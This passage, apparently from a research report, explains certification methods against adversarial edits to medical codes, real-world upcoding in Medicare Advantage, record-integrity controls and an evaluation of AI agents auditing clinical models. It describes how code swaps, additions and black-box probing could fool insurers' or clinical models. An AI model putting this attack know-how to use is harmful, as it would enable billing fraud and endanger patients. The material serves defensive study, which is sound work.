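Substitution noise doesn't cover codes that an attacker adds or deletes. For these, the noise has to act on the list of zeros and ones that represents a visit. Flipping every position with the same small probability fails on health records. With 8,692 possible codes, a probability of 0.01 adds about 87 false codes to a visit that holds about four real ones. The average record would then have about 3,400 false codes and 164 real ones. That probability is also too low for a certificate, because in the worst case an attacker who changes one position could cut a 95% vote to 1%.

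Bojchevski and colleagues solve this with two probabilities, p₋ for deleting a code that is present and p₊ for adding one that is absent. They call the method sparsity-aware because it can delete a large share of a record's few codes while adding almost none of the absent ones.

They tested it on Cora-ML, a collection of scientific papers. A neural network predicts each paper's topic from its citations and from which of 2,879 words occur in its abstract. The average abstract contains about 51 of them. The table gives the average number of word changes they could certify, for deletions alone and additions alone.

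| Noise | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ = 0.1, p₋ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate probabilities clearly help. Accuracy on unaltered papers varied by at most 2% across several noise levels. Deleting words at random apparently did little harm, perhaps because many words in an abstract indicate its topic. Changes to the citations were harder to certify. A coded visit is shorter than an abstract and the vocabulary of codes is three times as large, so even p₊ = 0.01 would be far too high.

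### What random deletion could certify in a health record

When p₊ = 0, the noise only deletes codes, and the proof is simple. Suppose every copy loses each code with probability 0.8, and the model still predicts correctly on 95% of a genuine record's copies.

If an attacker adds r false codes, the noise removes all of them from a fraction 0.8^r of the copies. These copies are no different from copies of the genuine record, so at least 0.95 × 0.8^r of the votes are still correct. This bound is 61% for two added codes but 49% for three, which is less than a majority, so the certificate covers up to two added codes.

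Deletions are easier to cover. If an attacker deletes r codes, the copies of the altered record match the copies of the genuine record from which the noise deleted the same r codes. These are a fraction 0.8^r of the genuine record's copies. Only 5% of the genuine record's copies give the wrong prediction, so at most 0.05/0.8^r of the matching ones do. For ten deletions this is 47%, so the right prediction keeps its majority.

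A swap is a deletion plus an addition. After r swaps, at least 0.8^r − 0.05 of the votes remain correct, which is 59% for two swaps and 46% for three. This certificate covers swaps to any code in the dictionary, while the earlier one covered only swaps within the same category.

Certifying five swaps in this way would require noise that deletes at least 87% of the codes, even if the vote were unanimous. An average record would keep about 21 of its 164 codes. The heart-failure patient with 23 codes would keep three, which is probably too few for a model to predict much from.

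A hospital doesn't know whether the record it received is genuine. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate for the received record also covers the genuine one, provided that the two differ by no more than the budget. But the changes are now counted from the received record to the genuine one, which reverses additions and deletions. If an attacker added codes, recovering the genuine record means deleting them, so the limit is ten. If an attacker deleted codes to hide an illness, recovering it means adding them back, and the limit is only two. Random deletion would therefore protect better against an attacker who makes a patient look sicker than against one who conceals a disease.

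### Ranges instead of votes

Interval bound propagation avoids random copies altogether. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied it to text. For a coded record, it would work as follows:

1. For each code, find the lowest and highest value of every embedding coordinate among the code and its substitutes.
2. Add these limits within each visit. If one code can contribute between 0.2 and 0.5 to a coordinate and another between −0.1 and 0.3, their sum lies between 0.1 and 0.8.
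3. Calculate the range of possible outputs from each layer of the network, using the ranges from the layer before.
4. Check the range of the final score. If it lies entirely on one side of the threshold, no permitted substitution can change the prediction.

This method takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction and gives a definite answer instead of one with 99% confidence. However, its ranges are too wide because it lets every coordinate vary independently, although a real code has one fixed combination of values. In a recurrent network, the excess width can grow with each of the 39 visits until the final range includes both predictions.

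The basic version also lets every code change at once, instead of at most five. For logistic regression, adding the five largest effects gives the exact answer. With attention, this sum isn't exact in general because the effect of one code depends on the others.

Training can narrow the ranges by minimising the worst loss they allow. Jia and colleagues compared this method with two others on film reviews. Under attack, ordinary training reached only 12% accuracy, and training on extra altered reviews reached only 41%. In Wang and colleagues' later comparison, an interval-trained model correctly classified 72.2% of altered film reviews and 82.3% of altered news articles. Wang and colleagues list this method among the defences without a guarantee, but a final range entirely on the correct side of the threshold does guarantee the prediction.

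### WordDP and its text results

WordDP, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing results from a database without exposing any one person's entry. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set of results O,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O].

Wang and colleagues treat a sentence as the database and its words as the entries. If the inequality holds for all sentences within L substitutions of each other, a label's average score can change by at most a factor of e^ε. In the worst case, the correct label loses this factor and a rival gains it. The prediction is therefore safe if

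E[f_c(X)] > e^(2ε) · max E[f_i(X)],

where f_c is the score of the predicted label c, and the maximum runs over all other labels i. If the averaged scores for the heart-failure patient were 0.70 and 0.30, their ratio would be 2.33, so ε would have to be below 0.42. At ε = 1.5, the predicted label needs about 95% of the total score, and almost no film review met the condition at that level.

WordDP creates randomness by sampling versions of a sentence with up to L words replaced by synonyms, then averages the model's scores for them. Versions that barely change the prediction get more weight, at most 1.65 times that of the others when ε = 1. Certifying one film review took 6.25 seconds, compared with 230 seconds for SAFER, an earlier smoothing method.

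Wang and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with PWWS, the word-swapping attack that Ye and colleagues later used on medical codes. Without a defence, the network correctly classified 17.2% of the altered film reviews and 19.4% of the altered news articles. With WordDP, the best results were 97.2% and 71.9%, but these cover only texts whose unaltered version had a certificate. They are therefore not comparable with the results for interval training, which include every altered text. A higher ε raised WordDP's accuracy but reduced the number of certified texts, so the 97.2% may apply to a small share of the reviews.

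The 71.9% accuracy under attack suggests that the certificates may not have covered these attacks. A certified article keeps its prediction under any attack its certificate covers, and the model classified nearly all the unaltered articles correctly, yet it misclassified more than a quarter of the altered versions. One possible explanation is that PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, while the certificate's synonym sets may come from word embeddings, so the attack may have used words outside those sets. SAFER had the same problem, with 64.7% accuracy on news. A certificate for medical codes would fail in the same way if an attacker chose codes from outside the substitute sets.

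The proof also seems to have a gap. Suppose L = 1 and an attacker replaces 496 with 491.8 in a record that contains 496 and 305.00. A record with 496 and 303.93 is one change away from the genuine record but two changes away from the altered one, so it can be sampled from the genuine record but never from the altered one. Its probability therefore drops from a positive number to zero, which no finite ε allows. This problem disappears if L is large enough for every replaceable code to change, because both records then have the same candidates. For a budget of five in a record of 164 codes, a developer would need a different proof.

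### From a failed attack to a proof

Researchers normally use greedy search to find attacks, and failing to find one does not by itself prove that none exists. Bao and colleagues nevertheless use it for certification in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, and argue that this works for any classifier that satisfies a mild smoothness condition.

A bound from Orsini and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, shows how this is possible. Let d be the model's lead, the probability of the right label minus that of the strongest wrong one. For a smooth model,

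d_greedy ≤ e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) · d_best,

where d_greedy is the lead that remains after a full greedy search, d_best is the lead after the best possible attack with the same budget, and γ is the submodularity ratio introduced earlier. Orsini and colleagues use the bound to judge the quality of attacks, but it also gives a certificate. If d_greedy is greater than e^(−γ), then d_best must be positive, which means that even the best attack fails.

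With two labels and γ = 1, the model must still give the right label a probability above 68% after the greedy search. The requirement rises to 80% for γ = 0.5 and to 95% for γ = 0.1.

The difficulty lies in finding γ. Nearly every neural network is smooth to some degree, which is why the condition counts as mild, but a proof needs actual numbers. In one case of Orsini and colleagues' theorem, γ is at least

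(‖∇f‖ + mζ/2) / (‖∇f‖ + Mζ/2),

where ‖∇f‖ is the size of the gradient, ζ is the number of changes, and m and M limit how far the output can stray from the gradient's prediction. If the gradient has size 1, m is 0, M is 2 and the budget is five, γ is only guaranteed to be at least 0.17. The model would then need a probability above 92% after the attack. Estimating M from a sample of records would be easier than proving it, but the result would no longer be a certificate.

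Bao and colleagues tested their method on neural networks with what they call safety-critical data, and their abstract names no health dataset.

Successful attacks also limit certification, because a record that an attack has broken cannot be certified against that attack. One of Orsini and colleagues' fake-news detectors was right about only 13% of articles after the attack, so its certified accuracy at that budget can't exceed 13%. Wang, Han and colleagues broke three heart-failure networks on every health record with a single change, so no valid method could have certified any of those records against one unrestricted change. Certifying such records would require either strict rules about which changes are plausible or a different model.

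### What certificates would leave out

No certificates for medical codes seem to have been published up to 2026. Wang built the detectors RADAR and MATCH for patient data, but worked on certificates for text and single-variable time series, including electrocardiograms. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* identifies eight kinds of robustness, only one of which concerns adversarial attacks; others include robustness to missing data and to wrong labels. Random-deletion smoothing is probably the easiest method to try on codes, since it needs no substitute sets and works with existing model designs.

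Even a valid certificate on codes wouldn't cover an invented visit unless the budget were large enough for all the visit's codes and the model had an empty visit to put them in. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies sequences against insertions, deletions and substitutions by deleting elements at random. It might be adapted to cover invented visits by deleting whole visits. The model would then vote across many copies of a record, each with different visits deleted. If each copy lost 60% of its visits and the model was right on 95% of copies, at least 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the votes would still be correct after one visit was invented, whatever codes it contained. However, the model would have to predict from about 16 of the average patient's 39 visits. Covering three invented visits at the same 95% accuracy would require deleting about 81% of visits.

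The certified budget can also be too small. In the example with 80% deletion, random deletion could certify only two changes, but the attack on the heart-failure record made three swaps. A certificate for two changes would have been correct for that patient but would not have covered the attack.

Larger budgets cover medically important changes, so a certificate can guarantee a wrong prediction for a patient whose codes are correct. A developer could exclude such changes from the guarantee, for example by covering swaps between similar codes but not the deletion of a major diagnosis. However, this would give an attacker an obvious reason to delete the major diagnosis.

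*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. It cites attacks that defeat certificates that are correct in theory by exploiting floating-point arithmetic, the rounded numbers with which computers calculate. A forger in a hospital could get around a proof about the model's input more simply, by altering the prediction after the model produces it or by changing more codes than the budget allows. Only controls on the record system itself can limit how many codes one person can change.

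## What is known from health systems in use

There appears to be no public record of anyone changing medical codes to fool a clinical model in routine use. The attacks described so far all took place in researchers' experiments. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reported in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that cutting-edge attacks had not yet appeared in health care, and no confirmed case seems to have become public since.

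A lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen. To discover one, a hospital would have to notice that a code had changed, work out that the change had altered a prediction, and show that it was deliberate. The three swaps in the heart-failure record could pass for ordinary coding choices. Few people may be looking for such attacks. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, noted that senior decision-makers at hospitals and insurers generally did not know that adversarial examples existed.

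Choosing codes for money, on the other hand, is common and well documented.

### Codes chosen for payment

In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a fixed monthly sum for each Medicare member they cover, with higher payments for sicker members. GAO's *Program Integrity* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, explains how diagnosis codes determine the adjustment. Similar diagnoses are grouped into a category, and each category has a factor that enters the member's risk score. If a plan received $1,000 a month for an average member and one category added 0.3 to the score, a single false diagnosis in that category would bring the plan about $300 more a month.

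This risk score is a model in use that takes medical codes as input, and people do manipulate those codes through upcoding, which means billing for a more serious condition or a more expensive service than the patient's care justifies. Because the score is a published formula rather than a neural network, people can find out which codes increase payment without a search algorithm.

Federal auditors found that two Medicare Advantage plans, run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, had overcharged the government by almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). The Justice Department said that a primary care company had submitted false diagnosis codes for three years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*). In a smaller case, a home health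 company allegedly inflated codes through its contracts with two insurers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*). Both care providers settled, so the claims against them remain allegations.

Official estimates of the total are much larger, but they measure improper payments, which can result from honest mistakes or missing paperwork as well as fraud. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts improper payments in Medicare Advantage at $23.67 billion, or 6.09% of spending. Most of this money went to plans whose records did not support the diagnoses they had submitted. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, cites an estimate of $56.7 billion for the whole programme.

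CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)* reports $19.20 billion in net overpayments for Medicare Advantage, after subtracting underpayments. Together with the gross figure, this implies roughly $21 billion in overpayments and $2 billion in underpayments. Honest mistakes alone would probably be more evenly split. But reviewers ask for proof of the diagnoses a plan submitted, so they are better at finding false diagnoses than missing ones.

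Many clinical sequence models learn from insurance claims. If a payment rule rewards extra diagnoses, some of those diagnoses will end up in the training data and in the records later given to the model. This resembles data poisoning, except that the people who add the false codes don't choose them for their effect on a prediction and may not know that the model exists.

### Would the same incentives carry over to models?

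Finlayson and colleagues argue that healthcare providers would have both the motive and the means to attack a model. Providers already shape their records to influence insurers' decisions, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to approve claims and look for fraud. Attack methods could automate the search for combinations of codes that bring in the most money or avoid a rejection.

The researchers' best example uses only accurate codes. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome (277.7) in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended billing for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome instead. In the researchers' illustration, an insurer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity. The insurer pays after the provider replaces metabolic syndrome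 with high blood pressure and adds two codes for high blood lipids. Under the definition used for attacks on health records, this counts as one substitution and two additions, well within a limit of five changes. Checking the codes against the notes would reveal no error if the patient really had all these conditions.

In the FAQ, Finlayson describes existing billing practice as close to guessing and checking. Several codes may fit the same diagnosis, and doctors rarely learn why an insurer rejected a code. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on this process, and some providers were already investing in software to optimise it. A billing company that submits thousands of claims and records which ones the insurer pays is in effect running a slow black-box attack.

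The argument that people have a motive to alter records is strong for models that decide on payment and weaker for models that predict illness. A hospital gains nothing by changing a heart-failure score that only its own doctors use. Finlayson suggests asking whether the party that supplies the data wants a different result from the party that runs the model, and accepts that the answer will often be no. That answer may change when an insurer starts using the same score to approve treatment. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs a strong painkiller that an insurer would refuse based on its risk model. The doctor could enter a specially chosen pattern of codes in the record to get the drug approved.

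### Simpler ways to do harm

One objection is that someone who can edit a patient's record has no need to fool a model. They could injure the patient by deleting an allergy or changing a drug dose, or make money by recording a treatment that was never given. Finlayson largely accepts this where the aim is to hurt someone. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). He also notes that researchers have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few people seem motivated to do it.

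The objection is less convincing when the motive is financial. Choosing between two defensible codes is harder to prosecute than inventing a treatment, which is plainly fraud. Better checks may also push people from crude methods to subtle ones. Finlayson and colleagues describe an insurer that pays for mole removal only if an image model classifies the mole as cancerous. Fraudsters might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checked whose mole it was, they would have a reason to alter the right patient's picture imperceptibly. By this reasoning, sophisticated attacks may be absent partly because simple ones still work well.

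Some attackers can change only the data they submit. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) stresses that people who submit data can influence a model without access to the model or the computers it runs on. A clinic that sends claims to an insurer, for example, controls only its own codes, so it cannot delete an allergy from the insurer's system.

A control that prevents or reveals unauthorised edits to health records helps both when changed codes could mislead a model and when a patient's allergy has been removed from the record. Making the model resistant to changed codes helps only in the first case. A hospital with limited money therefore has good reason to secure the record system first.

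### Who can write to a record

Different people need different kinds of access, so no single control covers them all. The table lists the control that seems to fit each group best.

| Who | Why they have access | Most suitable control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | They write notes and diagnoses | Comparison with test results and prescriptions | False diagnoses that normally need no test |
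| Coders | They turn notes into codes | A second coder checks a sample against the notes | Choices between two defensible codes |
| Billing staff | They prepare claims | No right to change codes in the clinical record | Changes to claims, if the model reads claims |
| Outside vendors | They take dictation, review charts or visit patients | Separate accounts, with the source of every entry recorded | False entries made in the course of their work |
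| Intruders | They have no legitimate access | Strong login checks and protected copies of past visits | Edits through a stolen staff account |

In one experiment, closing half the visits stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks on HiTANet. There seem to be no other measurements of how well such controls protect a clinical model. The argument for them is based on how they work and on experience with billing.

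Access rights can protect records of old visits from changes, but they can't stop a doctor from entering a false diagnosis today. An audit log, which records who changed what and when, can't prevent this either, because the false entry looks like any other. The log can still reveal a pattern, such as a coder who uses a diagnosis that pays well five times as often as colleagues with similar patients. Five changed codes in one record would hardly show up in such a comparison.

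Limiting how often users can query the model makes it harder to search for harmful edits, unless the attacker has a stand-in model to test edits on. The limit has to cover near-identical records as well as named patients, because an attacker could otherwise spread the search over invented patients.

Some attackers may be able to get false information into a record without write access. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical scenario in which people visit doctors with scripted medical histories, and software that drafts notes from the conversation adds the false details to the record. Every login and log entry would be genuine. The paper also estimates that several kinds of insider attack would take 6 to 12 months to detect, but these estimates are hypothetical too.

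### Fingerprints of past visits

Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash of clinical data at the moment of capture. A hash is a short string calculated from the data, and changing even one code produces a different string. Before a model uses the record, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the data has changed since capture.

For a sequence of visits, a hospital could link the hashes:

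hₜ = H(vₜ, dₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here vₜ is the set of codes at visit t, dₜ is its date, hₜ₋₁ is the hash of the previous visit, and H is the hash function. Because each hash depends on the one before, the chain also reveals a forged date or an invented visit in the middle of the record. Most of the other defences do not cover these changes. The hospital has to keep the latest hash where the people who edit records can't replace it. Otherwise an attacker could recalculate the whole chain or cut off the last visits.

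If someone made the three swaps in the heart-failure record after the visits were over, the hashes of visits 2 and 5 would no longer match. But if the coder for visit 5 entered the false codes for neck pain and chronic bronchitis from the start, the hash would still match, because it only shows whether codes have changed since it was stored.

Honest corrections change a record's hash just as tampering does. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, raises the deeper objection that an attack and a useful workaround can look exactly the same. A doctor who knows that an automated system has misjudged a patient may adjust the input to get the right decision. Slee cites welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter clients' data in ways that made a scoring system's results match their own judgement. Since the right answer for a single patient is often unknown, nobody can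 reliably tell a workaround from an attack by looking at the data. Slee fears that hashes would turn doctors into supervised data-entry clerks and strengthen insurers, whose own attempts to game the system receive less attention.

This is a fair criticism of a system that blocks every change. A hospital could instead let staff correct records freely, but log the earlier version, who changed it and why. A reviewer could then see that an edit changed a prediction, and ask about it. The log would still expose a doctor's workaround to anyone who reads it, so it matters whether the insurer has access to it.

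### What audits catch

The best evidence on human review comes from Medicare Advantage, where CMS checks diagnosis codes on a large scale. According to GAO, CMS doesn't validate the codes before they enter a member's risk profile. Its main control is an audit after payment, in which reviewers compare a sample of diagnoses with medical records. In related reviews that estimate the error rate, a second reviewer must check every diagnosis that the first one rejects.

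These checks find many unsupported codes but do not seem to deter insurers from submitting them. The improper payment rate has stayed around 6% since 2023, and GAO concludes that CMS's measures are not effectively reducing it. A backlog of audits delays the recovery of overpayments. *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CMS proposed changes in November 2026 that it expects to bring in about $9 billion per payment year. That would be less than half of the estimated overpayments, and the proposal isn't final.

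If reviewing one member's diagnoses took an hour, reviewing all 35 million members in advance would occupy about 17,500 people for a year. A hospital that uses a clinical model has fewer patients to review, but its checks are more urgent. An insurer can repay money years later, but a patient whose risk score was too low may have gone untreated by then.

GAO notes that improper payment reviews check whether documents are present and are not designed to identify false ones. A doctor who enters a false diagnosis and writes a matching note would therefore usually pass. Punishment may deter some people whom these reviews would miss. The health department's inspector general barred more than 1,200 people and organisations from federal health programmes between October and March (Halleman, 2026, *HHS watchdog says it's targeting Medicaid, Medicare Advantage fraud*). This figure covers many kinds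 of misconduct, not just false codes.

### AI agents as security auditors

A hospital could also test its models before relying on them, but few have staff who know how to attack a neural network. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, examined whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write its own code for four tests:

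1. Shift the inputs slightly in a harmful direction and measure how far the model's AUC falls. The direction comes from a logistic regression that stands in for the model.
2. Try to tell from the model's output whether a patient was in its training data.
3. Compare the predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred.
4. Move a patient's values step by step towards those of a patient with the opposite prediction, and count the steps until the prediction changes.

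Each test gives a score s from 0 to 1, and the agent combines them into a Security Posture Score:

SPS = 100 × (0.35·s₁ + 0.25·s₂ + 0.20·s₃ + 0.20·s₄)

There were six tasks, one for each combination of three model types and two datasets. One dataset contained measurements of breast tumours, and the other contained the age, sex and six vital signs of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. Every agent attempted each task three times.

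| Agent | Fully correct runs | Average number of steps | Cost of all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, ended five runs without submitting a result and submitted an empty file in another. In its remaining failure, it got all four parts right but combined them into a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

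In a fully correct run, the agent's figures were within 5 points of Eniolade's for the total and within 0.10 for each part. The instructions outlined every attack, so the agents showed that they could carry out an audit, but not that they could discover a weakness nobody had told them about.

The audit is also open to question. The logistic regression for tumours scored only 0.004 on the first test because the shifts almost completely reversed its ranking of patients, yet the other three tests raised its total to 56.84. A model that the shifts reduced from perfect ranking to chance would score 0.5 on the first test, which seems generous. The boosted decision trees scored a perfect 1.0, but Eniolade acknowledges that the stand-in may have pointed in useless directions. The scoring system comes from an earlier preprint by Eniolade, and nobody else has validated it.

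None of the six models used medical codes or a sequence of visits. The first and last tests would make no sense for a clinical sequence model, because a code can't be changed by a small amount. An agent would instead have to search over substitutions, additions and deletions, and the hospital would have to specify which edits are realistic. Writing a greedy search is probably no harder than the tasks these agents completed, but Eniolade did not test this.

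Attackers can use the same ability. The two reliable agents cost less than a dollar per run, so a clerk who can edit records no longer needs to know how to program an attack. The agents in the study had the model file, which a clerk would normally lack. Even so, the availability of such cheap help weakens the objection that attackers will always prefer simpler ways to do harm.

### What the rules require

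No major rule sets a minimum level of resistance to changed medical codes. The closest is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a mistake. But it refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which does not clearly include a doctor or coder who enters a false code while doing their job.

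The EU AI Act covers many models that count as medical devices, as well as some that price health insurance or decide who is eligible for public health services. It exempts models built solely for research. Its duties for the covered models were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as insurance, and from August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

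In the United States, makers of internet-connected medical devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will find and fix security weaknesses. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends login controls, integrity checks and logs. Draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that contain AI adds data poisoning and model evasion to the threats that makers should consider. These requirements do not apply to software that only handles billing, or to some tools that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA's rules therefore often do not cover models that insurers use to approve claims, where the incentive to manipulate codes is strongest.

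The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to give each user a unique identity, record activity in their systems and protect electronic health information from improper alteration. These requirements cover the data a clinical model uses, whether or not the model is a medical device. The rule does not mention adversarial examples, and a hospital can comply with it fully even if its staff enter false codes.

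The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It distinguishes evasion, which changes the input to a trained model, from poisoning and privacy attacks, and discusses the limits of known defences. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary, but a hospital could include its categories in a vendor contract, for example by requiring the results of evasion tests on coded records and a description of the edits the testers allowed.
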